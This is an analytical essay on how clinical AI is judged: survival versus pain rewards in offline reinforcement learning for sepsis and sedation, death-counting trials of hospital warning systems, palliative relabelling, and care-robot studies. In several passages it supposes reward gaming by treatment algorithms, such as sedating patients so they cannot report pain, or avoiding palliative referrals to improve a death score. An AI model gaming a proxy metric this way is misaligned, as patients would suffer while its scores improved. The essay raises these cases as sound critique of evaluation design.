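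Software can learn a game by trying bad moves, but testing doses on patients this way would be unethical. Researchers therefore use *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns only from treatments that doctors have already given. It can combine good choices from many patients' records into a policy that no doctor followed from start to finish. But it has no evidence about treatments that nobody tried and tends to overestimate how well they work, so designers often restrict it to actions that are common in the records or penalise it for straying from them.

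### Survival as the whole reward

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known example, a system for choosing sepsis treatment called the AI Clinician. They developed it on records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They cut each record into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort the steps into 750 states. At each step the algorithm picked one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

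The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. Nothing else affected the reward, so it was the same for a survivor who went home well and one who was still on a ventilator.

Komorowski and colleagues then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, counting deaths in hospital because the records lacked 90-day survival. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated a value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the algorithm's. The algorithm recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations.

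If we ignore discounting, those two values correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. It is hard to believe that adjusting two kinds of treatment could save so many people, especially since all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed, as Komorowski and colleagues note. Their estimate gives extra weight to past patients whose doctors happened to make the choices the algorithm would have made. Riachi and colleagues point out that such an estimate may rest on far fewer patients than the dataset contains.

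They also excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. This makes sense for an algorithm trained for survival. But it also removed examples of doctors deciding that further treatment was not worth it, so the algorithm could not learn when to make that decision.

Survival rewards are still common. Two sepsis studies, *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) and *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026), give +15 at the end of the record for survival and −15 for death. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same values to train a language model that simulates a patient's response before choosing a dose. It adds smaller rewards for improving organ function and a penalty of 10 for breaking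 treatment guidelines. For tube feeding, *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards normal blood chemistry but scales those rewards so that survival "remains the dominant optimization objective".

Some treatment algorithms have no survival term in their reward. *Offline Deep Q Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, penalises organ failure at each step instead. This penalty doesn't measure the patient's experience, since organs can recover while the patient is frightened or in pain.

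Researchers know that survival is a crude target. In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) proposes maximising the probability of surviving the intensive-care stay, but notes that "not all survivors are the same", since many return to hospital or die early. Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward with only two values cannot reflect secondary aims such as a shorter stay.

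Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, try to distinguish among patients who survive. They had a language model read patients' discharge summaries and grade each course of illness from 1 to 5, then trained a reward function to reproduce the ranking. The resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, at about the same mortality as policies trained on outcomes alone.

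Their scale still ranks every survivor above every patient who died, even a survivor who is close to death, so it cannot represent a life below the neutral point. It also scores a rapid, possibly preventable death as 1 and a death after a long illness that resisted treatment as 2. That order makes sense for judging the doctors, but the patient who died slowly may well have suffered more.

### Pain relief with and without a penalty for death

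By contrast, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, found that none of the earlier algorithms they reviewed for choosing sedatives and painkillers included survival in the reward. One, for example, rewarded lower pain and steady heart and breathing rates. Romero-Hernández and Camara suspected that such an algorithm could learn to favour doses associated with less reported pain in intensive care but more deaths after discharge.

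To investigate, they used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays by 30,087 adults. Every hour, their algorithm suggested doses of opioids, benzodiazepines and two other sedatives, propofol and dexmedetomidine. One hour's readings show only part of a patient's condition, so a neural network first summarised everything recorded up to that point. The reward in hour t was

rₜ = −w_p × (1/T) × (pₜ / p_max) − w_d × m

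where pₜ is the pain score in that hour, p_max is the highest possible score, and T is the length of the stay in hours. The last term applies only in the final hour, and m is 1 if the patient had died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. Over a whole stay, the worst possible pain throughout costs w_p, and death costs w_d.

Romero-Hernández and Camara trained one policy on pain alone (w_d = 0) and a joint policy that weighted death ten times as heavily as pain. They penalised both policies for departing from the doctors' doses. They then measured how closely the doctors' doses agreed with each policy's suggestions in the fifth of stays held back from training.

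Patients whose doses were closer to either policy's tended to have less pain. But those with doses closer to the pain-only policy's died more often (rank correlation ρ = 0.119, on a scale from −1 to 1), while those with doses closer to the joint policy's died less often (ρ = −0.316). Both correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, though the first is weak.

The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. As patients' comorbidity scores rose, the pain-only policy moved towards more opioids and less propofol than the doctors gave, and the joint policy did the reverse. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so both must have relied on signs of comorbidity in the patient's history. For one very ill patient, the joint policy recommended lower opioid doses than the doctors gave or the pain-only policy recommended, which fits guidelines for frail patients.

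One explanation is that heavy opioid use kills some frail patients and only the joint policy learned to avoid it. But comorbidity could also produce these correlations even if the drugs had no effect on survival. The pain-only policy tended to suggest the doses typically given to patients with many illnesses, who die more often whatever they receive. The joint policy moved away from those doses as comorbidity rose, so close agreement with it may partly reflect better health.

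The pain results support the same conclusion. Agreement with the joint policy was more strongly linked to low pain than agreement with the pain-only policy was. If agreement were a good measure of what a policy would achieve, the pain-only policy should do at least as well on pain. Imperfect training might explain why it did not, but the same result would appear if healthier patients tended to have less pain, live longer and receive doses like the joint policy's.

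Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and say that they show associations, not causation. The study is a good reason to worry about leaving deaths out of the reward, but we can't tell from it whether the joint policy would save lives, or how many.

### How the weights settle the choice

An invented example shows how the ratio of w_d to w_p can determine which treatment has the higher expected reward. Under treatment X, which uses a lot of opioids, pain averages 2 out of 10, and 12% of patients die. Under treatment Y, pain averages 5 out of 10, and 8% die. With w_p set to 1 and no discounting, the expected reward is −0.2 − 0.12 × w_d for X and −0.5 − 0.08 × w_d for Y.

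| Weight on death (w_d) | Treatment X | Treatment Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.50 | X |
| 5 | −0.80 | −0.90 | X |
| 7.5 | −1.10 | −1.10 | tie |
| 10 | −1.40 | −1.30 | Y |

At ten to one, one more percentage point of risk of death counts as much as one more point of pain, out of ten, throughout the stay. People could reasonably disagree about that ratio. Romero-Hernández and Camara required death to outweigh the worst possible pain, but they seem to have chosen ten because of how well their networks performed on validation data, and they do not report asking patients about it.

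Discounting also changes the exchange rate between death and pain. The discount factor was 0.99 per hour, so at admission the penalty for a death at the end of a five-day stay counts for only about 30% of its full size. Constant pain over the same stay counts for about 58%. The effective ratio at admission is therefore about five to one instead of ten to one, and the algorithm would choose X after all. For a ten-day stay, the ratio falls to about 2.4 to one.

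The AI Clinician also used a discount factor of 0.99, but its steps were four hours long and its records covered at most three days, so the final reward kept about 83% of its value. The organ-failure study used a factor of 0.7 to emphasise short-term effects, so a change six steps ahead counted for 12% of its full value.

A deeper problem is that one ratio cannot suit every patient. On the lifetime-welfare formula, a patient who would otherwise live another 20 years at a quality of 0.6 loses 12 units by dying. Five days of the worst pain, at a quality of −1 instead of 0.6, would reduce the same patient's total by about 0.02 units, so the ratio should be over 500 to one. A patient with a month left at around the neutral point loses almost nothing by dying, so the ratio should be close to zero.

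A reward dominated by survival is roughly right for many younger patients but badly wrong for some who are dying. If severe pain in intensive care leads to years of chronic pain, pain relief should count for more in younger patients too. Designers could weight survival and pain relief differently for each patient, but they would have to forecast how good the patient's remaining life will be. The software would also treat some people's deaths as less bad than others', which is what many disabled people fear from quality scores.

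### Taking deaths out of the reward

*MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) leaves deaths out of the reward. Its system, medR, uses a language model to write reward functions for sepsis drugs, mechanical ventilation and dialysis in intensive care.

They argue that survival is too noisy to learn from. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so an algorithm that learns only from the final outcome will wrongly rate doses as helpful or harmful. They also warn that "simply maximizing survival may move the patient away from wellbeing". They use "Pyrrhic victory" for a case where an algorithm keeps the patient alive through aggressive treatment that does great harm along the way. The phrase is an analogy, citing work on the immune response to bacterial eye infections, and they do not show a patient who survived in this way.

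In medR, the reward for each step is

R = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × C(action)

Φ is a health score that is higher when vital signs and laboratory results are close to normal and the measurements are recent. It also shrinks over time, to discourage needlessly long stays. γ is the discount factor, C is a treatment penalty that grows with the dose, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If two treatments produce the same change in health, the gentler one receives a higher reward.

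The language model writes several candidate reward functions, and Xu and colleagues then use patient deaths as an outside check on them. They compare how each function scores past patients. A good candidate gives higher totals to patients who survived with stable organ function. It must also do well on two further checks, one favouring recent measurements and the other favouring improvement achieved with low doses.

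On sepsis records, the medR policy had an estimated value of −12.4, compared with −45.3 for a policy trained only on survival and −54.5 for the doctors. These values were calculated with another reward function written by a language model, so they don't show that fewer patients would die. Policies trained on the usual hand-written rewards tended to give higher doses, which supports penalizing treatment in the reward.

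Removing deaths from the reward, as medR does, doesn't necessarily conflict with what Romero-Hernández and Camara found. medR's health score penalises physiological danger signs, and its designers reject candidate rewards whose totals don't track survival. The pain-only policy had neither safeguard. A reward may not need a death term if another term reliably falls when patients are in danger.

medR does not measure experience either. When the discounted rewards for a whole stay are added up, the health scores in the middle cancel out, leaving only the last score, the first score and the treatment costs. If two patients start and finish in the same condition after equally long stays with the same doses, they earn the same total, even if one was in distress for most of the week. The dose penalty will discourage some unpleasant treatment, but it is a rough proxy for what treatment feels like.

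Xu and colleagues also disagree with Romero-Hernández and Camara about how long to keep counting deaths. In the survival rewards they compare with medR, they stop counting at discharge from intensive care, because an algorithm penalised for a death 60 days later that it could not have prevented might learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. This is a fair concern about training, but some late deaths may result from what happened in intensive care, such as heavy sedation, and a count that ends at discharge will miss them. Late deaths seem more useful as a separate check on the algorithm than as part of its reward, because their noise would then not distort training.

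### What past records leave out

Researchers judged all of these policies on old records, and records often leave out why a doctor did something. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested two sepsis models by changing the lactate level in patients' records. High lactate is a danger sign in sepsis, and guidelines call for more support when it rises. One model, trained to imitate doctors, reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate. The other, which was not given earlier doses and gave less weight to common actions, increased treatment by about 10%. The first model matched the doctors' doses far more closely, so a standard accuracy test would have favoured it.

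Ren and Liao attribute the model's vasopressor reductions at high lactate to comfort care. When a team stops vasopressors for a dying patient, the record shows high lactate followed by a lower dose, but doesn't label the change as palliative. A model can then copy the withdrawal for a patient who might recover. This explanation is plausible, but without labels they could not check which reductions were palliative. Some of the withdrawals were probably good decisions for patients who would have had a poor quality of life in their remaining time.

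Riachi and colleagues describe a related failure in which an algorithm, penalised when patients had high organ-failure scores, recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all these patients aggressively, and many did badly anyway, so the records could not show how much worse they would have done without treatment.

Romero-Hernández and Camara filled in missing pain scores by carrying the last one forward for a while and then estimating the rest from other readings. They also cite evidence that nearly 70% of intensive-care patients have pain that staff miss or undertreat. A deeply sedated patient cannot report pain, so an algorithm might improve its score by sedating people until they can't report any. The sedation might relieve their pain, though they would also lose any good moments they would have had awake. It might also leave them in pain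 that the score misses. This is a particular concern for the joint policy, which relied on the sedative propofol for the sickest patients.

None of these studies measured survivors' quality of life after discharge. Komorowski and colleagues recorded whether patients were alive at 90 days, and Romero-Hernández and Camara recorded whether they were alive 30 days after discharge. The summaries that the language model graded end at discharge. Romero-Hernández and Camara note that untreated pain in intensive care can become chronic, but a patient who lived with it for years would count in their data as a survivor with a few days of high pain scores.

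## Trials of health-system AI that count deaths

Researchers judged the sepsis and sedation algorithms on old records, but hospitals have also used simpler systems on their wards and compared how patients fared with and without them. Most of these systems only alert staff when they estimate from a patient's record that the patient is at high risk of dying or needing intensive care soon. Researchers usually judge whether the systems help by whether fewer patients die.

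There is little trial evidence that health-system AI reduces deaths. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) found ten randomised trials published up to November 2025, with about 100,000 patients in all. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. In eight trials the system improved some part of the process of care, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse. Only two trials reported fewer deaths, one using a sepsis prediction model and the other a machine-learning early warning system.

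Munoz and colleagues conclude that "patient-centered" benefits were uncommon. Their examples of such benefits are reductions in deaths, so an outcome can be patient-centred in this sense without measuring how patients felt.

### Two randomised trials of warnings

A trial in Taiwan with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients was an early success outside intensive care. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested software that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Doctors in the intervention group received the software's report, plus a warning message if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of people in an earlier reference population. About a tenth of emergency and ward patients scored that high.

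Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group and 4.3% in the control group had died. The risk of death at any given time was 17% lower in the intervention group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 1% to 30% lower. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose risk was 31% lower with the intervention.

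These high-risk patients also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. Lin and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand how the warnings reduced deaths. They report deaths and treatment, but no measure of patients' pain, distress or satisfaction. Several of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software.

The CONCERN trial, published in 2025, tested a different kind of warning in two US hospital systems. Its software looks for signs that nurses are worried. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy is every six. Another sign is a nurse holding back a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually slow. Every hour the software turns such patterns into a green, yellow or red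 score beside the patient's name in the electronic record.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a protocol by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), describes a plan to randomise 86 whole hospital units, because staff move between patients. The main outcomes were deaths in hospital and length of stay. The other outcomes were cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care, and readmissions within 30 days. Hospice and palliative patients were not eligible.

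The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. On units that showed the score, patients' risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower, and their stays were about 11% shorter. These patients were also about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

In the protocol, Rossetti and colleagues planned to survey and interview nurses and doctors about whether they understood and trusted the software, but planned no questions for patients. The omission matters because the warnings in both trials led to more intensive care, where staff miss or undertreat a great deal of pain. Most patients probably welcome a shorter stay, but length of stay is at best a rough proxy for their comfort.

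### Why trials count deaths

Mortality has advantages as an endpoint in trials like these. Doctors and nurses knew which patients had warnings, and this could bias a pain score but not a record of whether the patient died. Mortality can be measured even in patients who are too ill or confused to fill in a questionnaire. Counting deaths is also inexpensive, so researchers can follow the tens of thousands of patients needed to detect a difference of half a percentage point.

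If each patient whose death the Taiwanese warnings prevented lived five more years at a quality of 0.6, each would gain 3 units of lifetime welfare. The trial had one fewer death for about every 143 patients, so the average gain would be 0.021 units per patient, or about eight days of life at a quality of 1. If only a tenth of patients had warnings, the warnings would have to reduce each of those patients' welfare by the equivalent of nearly 80 such days to cancel the benefit, which is far more than the harm from extra blood tests and a hard week in intensive care.

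The gain is smaller if the patients who were saved were close to death anyway. If each lived only one more month, at a quality of 0.3, the gain is about an hour and a half per patient, or 15 hours for each patient with a warning. One bad day in intensive care could cancel that gain. The trial's main result covers only 90 days, so it does not distinguish between these cases. Tracking deaths for longer would help a good deal, even without any questionnaire.

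Researchers can also overstate how many deaths are preventable. Rossetti and colleagues write that more than 330,000 hospital patients a year die of cardiac arrest and sepsis that could have been avoided with earlier detection and treatment. If 3.6% of hospital deaths were avoidable, as the English case-record review estimated, 330,000 avoidable deaths would imply over nine million hospital deaths a year, about three times the number of Americans who die each year in or out of hospital. Even allowing for differences between the countries, most of the 330,000 deaths cannot have been avoidable.

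### Before and after in New Jersey

Hospitals can also test a warning system without randomising anyone, by comparing deaths before and after they introduce it. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises one such study, of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in the RWJBarnabas Health system. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial tool built into a widely used electronic health record. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and automatically notifies a rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest risk category.

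Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. So about a quarter of the apparent improvement arose because patients in the later period were already less likely to die. Adjustment can remove only differences that the records capture, and with no comparison hospitals, any other improvement in care over the same period would look like an effect of the tool. Deaths in hospital can also fall because more dying patients go home or to a hospice. The summary gives no figures for deaths after discharge and mentions no measure of patients' experience.

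The prediction may have mattered less than how staff responded to it. Edelson (2024) compared six warning scores across 362,926 patient encounters and found that NEWS, a free score that uses no AI, significantly outperformed the Epic index. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the New Jersey study, says the reduction in deaths was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm." The hospitals had also trained staff and spent several years deciding when to send alerts and to whom.

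### CHARTwatch and non-palliative deaths

CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, shows why counting every death can be a mistake. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system sorts everyone on the general medicine ward into low, medium or high risk every hour, using their age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results. When a patient becomes high-risk, the system pages the doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Staff then assess the patient and check vital signs more often.

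The team had wanted no more than two false alerts for each correct one, to avoid wearing staff out. In use, about 27% of patients with an alert went on to die or to move to intensive care, a higher-care unit or palliative care, so there were nearly three false alerts for each correct one. On an average day, the service had 84 patients and about 2.6 alerts. In the first months, about 65% of alerts led to vital-sign checks as frequent as the protocol required, and later 74% did.

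Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated CHARTwatch by comparing 13,649 admissions to the ward before and after its introduction. Their main outcome was death in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care. These deaths fell from 2.1% of admissions to 1.6%. After adjustment, the risk was 26% lower, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to no change.

There were 4,023 admissions in the later period, according to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients*, so the difference comes to about 20 deaths. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises research in emergency medicine, calculated that the result would lose its statistical significance if only seven patients had had a different outcome. It also notes that part of the data dates from the pandemic, and that four of the researchers helped invent CHARTwatch and may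 gain a stake in the company that acquired it. (The podcast's guest for this episode was the hospital group's own director of AI commercialisation.)

Verma and colleagues also looked at 8,470 admissions to heart, lung and kidney wards that did not use CHARTwatch. Non-palliative deaths fell there too, from 2.1% to 1.9%. When they compared the change on the general ward with the change on these wards, the estimated risk of non-palliative death was 21% lower with CHARTwatch, but the confidence interval ran from 50% lower to 24% higher. CHARTwatch may well save lives, but this study is only moderate evidence that it does.

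Palliative deaths are left out because of how staff use the alerts. Once a day, the system emails the palliative care team a list of patients who have become high-risk for the first time. The team then asks each patient's doctor whether a palliative consultation would help. An alert can therefore lead to a rescue, or to a conversation after which the patient chooses comfort over further treatment. If that patient then dies on the ward, the system has worked as intended, but counting all deaths would make it look like a failure.

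An invented ward with 1,000 patients shows the difficulty.

| What the alerts lead to | Non-palliative deaths | Palliative deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 30 | 51 |
| Staff save five patients | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Staff relabel five dying patients as palliative | 16 | 35 | 51 |
| Five patients choose comfort care over treatment that would have kept them alive until discharge | 21 | 35 | 56 |

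If a hospital judged the system on all deaths, the last row would look worst, even though those five patients received the care they wanted. The hospital could improve its score by stopping the daily email to the palliative care team. Software trained on that score would have the same incentive, because it would lose points even for deaths that were expected and accepted.

Counting only non-palliative deaths removes that incentive but creates one to relabel patients as palliative, because relabelling five dying patients lowers the count as much as saving five. The recoding at some Canadian hospitals shows that this is a practical concern. The concern is greater for CHARTwatch because the system itself brings high-risk patients to the palliative care team's attention, which could in principle account for some of the fall in non-palliative deaths.

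Reporting both counts would show whether deaths had fallen or only changed category, but not whether the relabelled patients were better off. These patients might have gained a lot in their last days, without living any longer, if the new label brought pain relief and an end to painful procedures. They gained nothing if staff changed only the code. Finding out which happened requires asking patients or their families, or at least checking what care the patients received. The results that Verma and colleagues summarise cover only deaths, so they don't show, for example, how well patients slept when nurses checked on them every one to two hours, as a senior doctor at the hospital describes.

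### Predicting death to start a conversation

Software can also be used to predict death rather than prevent it. According to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in that field. The aim is usually to find patients who would benefit from talking about what they want while they still can.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) cite evidence in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* that oncologists identify fewer than half of their patients who will die within six to twelve months. Most people with cancer die without a documented conversation about their goals and treatment preferences.

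A randomised trial took place at nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania. Each week, an algorithm estimated every scheduled patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received an email that compared their number of serious illness conversations with their colleagues' and listed up to six high-risk patients due the following week, all with a risk of at least 10%. On the morning of each listed appointment, the clinician also received a text reminder, unless they had opted out. The clinics started at different times, in random order, so those still waiting served as controls.

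After 16 weeks, clinicians held these conversations in 15.2% of encounters with high-risk patients, compared with 3.6% without the prompts. The effect largely lasted in a 40-week follow-up with 20,506 patients, where the rates were 13.5% and 3.4% (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*).

The follow-up also reports the care of patients who died. Among them, 7.5% had chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% in the control period. The difference was significant, but its size is uncertain. The raw figures imply a 30% reduction in the odds, while the adjusted estimate is 75%. Only 24 patients in the control period were treated this late, so the adjusted estimate depends heavily on how the statistical model accounts for changes over time and differences between clinics.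 The prompts had no significant effect on deaths in hospital, intensive care in the last month, or hospice use.

A death count would be a poor way to judge this system, because patients who choose gentler treatment might live slightly longer or die slightly sooner, and either could be what they wanted. Earlier research had linked such conversations to better mood, better quality of life and less distress. Manz and colleagues did not measure these outcomes, but they recommend that future trials do. A documented conversation is also a proxy. If clinics paid for the number of notes, clinicians could hold rushed conversations that upset patients and change nothing.

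A later trial of the same approach will send prompts to patients as well as clinicians. The protocol, *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*, covers about 5,500 high-risk patients and includes interviews with some of them. Its primary outcome is still the time until a clinician documents a conversation.

### Delirium as the target

A large trial in Ontario targets delirium, a sudden state of confusion that can leave patients agitated and disoriented. It affects about one in four adults in hospital, according to Unity Health Toronto, and up to 40% of cases are preventable. Preventing it takes fairly ordinary care, including attention to sleep, nutrition and the underlying illness, but wards rarely have enough staff to provide this to everyone.

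The trial covers 13 hospitals and about 15,000 patients, and runs until 31 March 2027. Its model predicts delirium from ten routine facts about a patient, such as age, medical conditions and laboratory results, with a stated accuracy of 70%. Staff can then concentrate on the patients at greatest risk. Nicole Lafreniere-Davis, who advises the trial as a patient partner, says her husband's delirium brought "fear, confusion, sadness" to him and the whole family.

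Delirium is in one respect a better target than death, because preventing it should improve both quality and length of life. It is usually bad for the patient while it lasts, and it can lead to dementia and raise the risk of dying. But delirium is harder to count than death. Nurses who watch for it more closely will find more cases, which could make a successful programme look like a failure. Heavy sedation could hide the signs and make a programme look more successful than it is. The trial will be most informative if staff check for delirium in the same way whether or not they have the model's predictions.

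### A trial that measured both

The Whole System Demonstrator, an earlier telehealth trial without AI, measured survival and experience together, which the AI trials did not. It was a large English trial in people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and it randomised general practices, rather than individual patients, to telehealth or usual care. Patients in the telehealth group took readings such as blood pressure, weight or blood oxygen at home, and the equipment sent the results to staff who could respond.

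Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality*, followed 3,230 people from 179 practices for a year. In the telehealth group, 4.6% died, compared with 8.3% in the usual-care group. Such a large effect is surprising because the share admitted to hospital, the trial's main outcome, fell only from 48.2% to 42.9%.

Cartwright, Hirani and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of telehealth on quality of life and psychological outcomes over 12 months*, gave questionnaires to 1,573 of the participants. They found no meaningful difference between the groups in quality of life, anxiety or depression at four or twelve months.

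The results for survival and quality of life are compatible. They would conflict only if quality of life fell along with deaths. If telehealth lengthened lives and left their quality unchanged, it increased lifetime welfare for everyone whose quality of life was above the neutral point. At a steady quality of 0.6, with deaths spread evenly over the year, the fall in deaths adds about 0.011 units per person, or 2%, in the first year, and more later as the survivors live on.

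The questionnaire results are, however, evidence against the claim that home monitoring makes people feel better or less anxious. They also provide some evidence that it does not make people feel much worse, which was a reasonable fear because the equipment reminds them every day that they are ill.

We can learn little from these quality-of-life averages about the people whom telehealth kept alive. Telehealth led to about four extra survivors for every 100 participants. If those four had a quality of life of only 0.2 and everyone else had 0.6, the average among the living would drop from 0.60 to about 0.58, a change too small for such a study to detect. Nobody can identify the four either, because we don't know which survivors would have died under usual care.

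### Scoring hospitals by 30-day mortality

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, publishes hospitals' 30-day death rates for heart failure and uses them to set bonuses and penalties. This raises the same worry as counting every death against CHARTwatch. A hospital that stops life-prolonging treatment when dying patients want it to might lose money, and might then stop offering the choice.

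Chen, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between Hospital 30-Day Mortality Rates for Heart Failure*, looked for signs of this in the records of 93,920 patients admitted to 272 hospitals between 2008 and 2014. They measured how often each hospital decided within about the first two days to give a patient only comfort care. They left out later decisions because most patients whose deaths are predictable switch to comfort care before they die, so hospitals with many deaths would automatically have had high rates.

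Before adjustment, the share of patients who died within 30 days rose steadily from 9.6% in the fifth of hospitals that used early comfort care least to 12.2% in the fifth that used it most. After adjustment for differences between hospitals' patients, the rank correlation between early comfort care and the death rate was only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The abstract gives the p-value as 0.66, but the text gives 0.066, which fits a correlation of this size among about 190 hospitals. A p-value of 0.066 is close enough to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a weak link remains quite possible.

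Any such link probably makes little difference to most hospitals. When Chen and colleagues also adjusted the death rates for early comfort care, the rates fell by an average of 0.07 percentage points at hospitals that used it at least as often as the median. The median death rate was 10.9%, so a change of that size would seldom affect a hospital's standing. A few hospitals with very high rates of early comfort care, the highest about 40%, might be exceptions.

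Hospitals did not visibly reduce early comfort care either. The share of patients who received it was 2.6% in 2008 and 2.5% in 2013. Yet hospice use among Medicare patients who died had doubled between 2000 and 2012, so one might have expected early comfort care in hospitals to grow too. Public scoring could have prevented that growth, but so could the difficulty of predicting when a patient with heart failure will die. All the hospitals were subject to scoring, so the study has no unscored group for comparison.

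The evidence that scoring changes records is stronger, at least where changing a code improves the score. Recoding patients as palliative directly improved the Canadian hospitals' ratio. A hospital gains nothing from such recoding if the formula ignores the code, so a finding of no manipulation under one scoring system is weak evidence about another. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues saw no drop in survival after day 30 among surgical patients, but this is weak evidence about delayed deaths in a transplant programme such as Newark's, which risked closure.

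## Care robots and monitoring of older people

Researchers who test hospital AI mostly count deaths and leave out how patients feel, while those who test companion robots mostly score mood and behaviour instead of deaths. Researchers who study bed sensors, lifting machines and nursing-home software often count falls, pressure sores and the use of restraints, which are closely related to both survival and how people feel.

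### What the machines do

Care robots are more common in Japan than almost anywhere else. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, describe 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017, of which 26% used at least one:

- Monitoring robots, in 15% of the homes, tell staff when a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help.
- Transfer aids, in 8%, help staff move residents, for example from bed to wheelchair.
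- Mobility robots, in 5%, help residents get about, use the toilet and bathe.
- Communication robots, in 3%, offer residents comfort and company.

I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes* lists bed sensors among the monitoring robots, though they do little more than send alerts. This is a somewhat loose use of "robot", since Japan's industry ministry says a robot must sense, decide and act physically.

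Care workers wear some of the transfer aids. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* describes the Muscle Suit, whose air-powered artificial muscles support the wearer during a lift, and HAL, which detects signals from the wearer's body and reduces stress on the lower back.

The best-known companion robot is PARO, a furry baby seal that moves its head, legs and tail. It makes real seal sounds, recognises voices and has touch sensors under its fur, according to *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* reports that a Japanese government research institute developed PARO, modelled on animal therapy, and that US regulators class it as a medical device.

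Machines for physical work can also change residents' daily lives. Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues (2022), in *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions*, took three nursing-home residents with severe care needs to more places in and around the home, using a robot that helps people get up. The residents' facial expressions improved. A study of three people is very weak evidence, and the outings probably contributed more to the improvement than the robot itself. But the robot made the outings easier, and death rates don't measure that benefit.

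### Mood as the outcome

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviews 34 randomised studies of robots designed for social contact, with 2,476 participants in 17 countries. Fourteen of the studies were of older people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, but 13 were of children who were autistic or in hospital, so the pooled results are not only about older people.

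They chose seven outcomes in advance and combined the trials that measured each one. The effect size, g, is the difference between the average scores of the robot and comparison groups, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive g means the robot group did better on average.

| Outcome | Trials | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
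| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 |
| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 |

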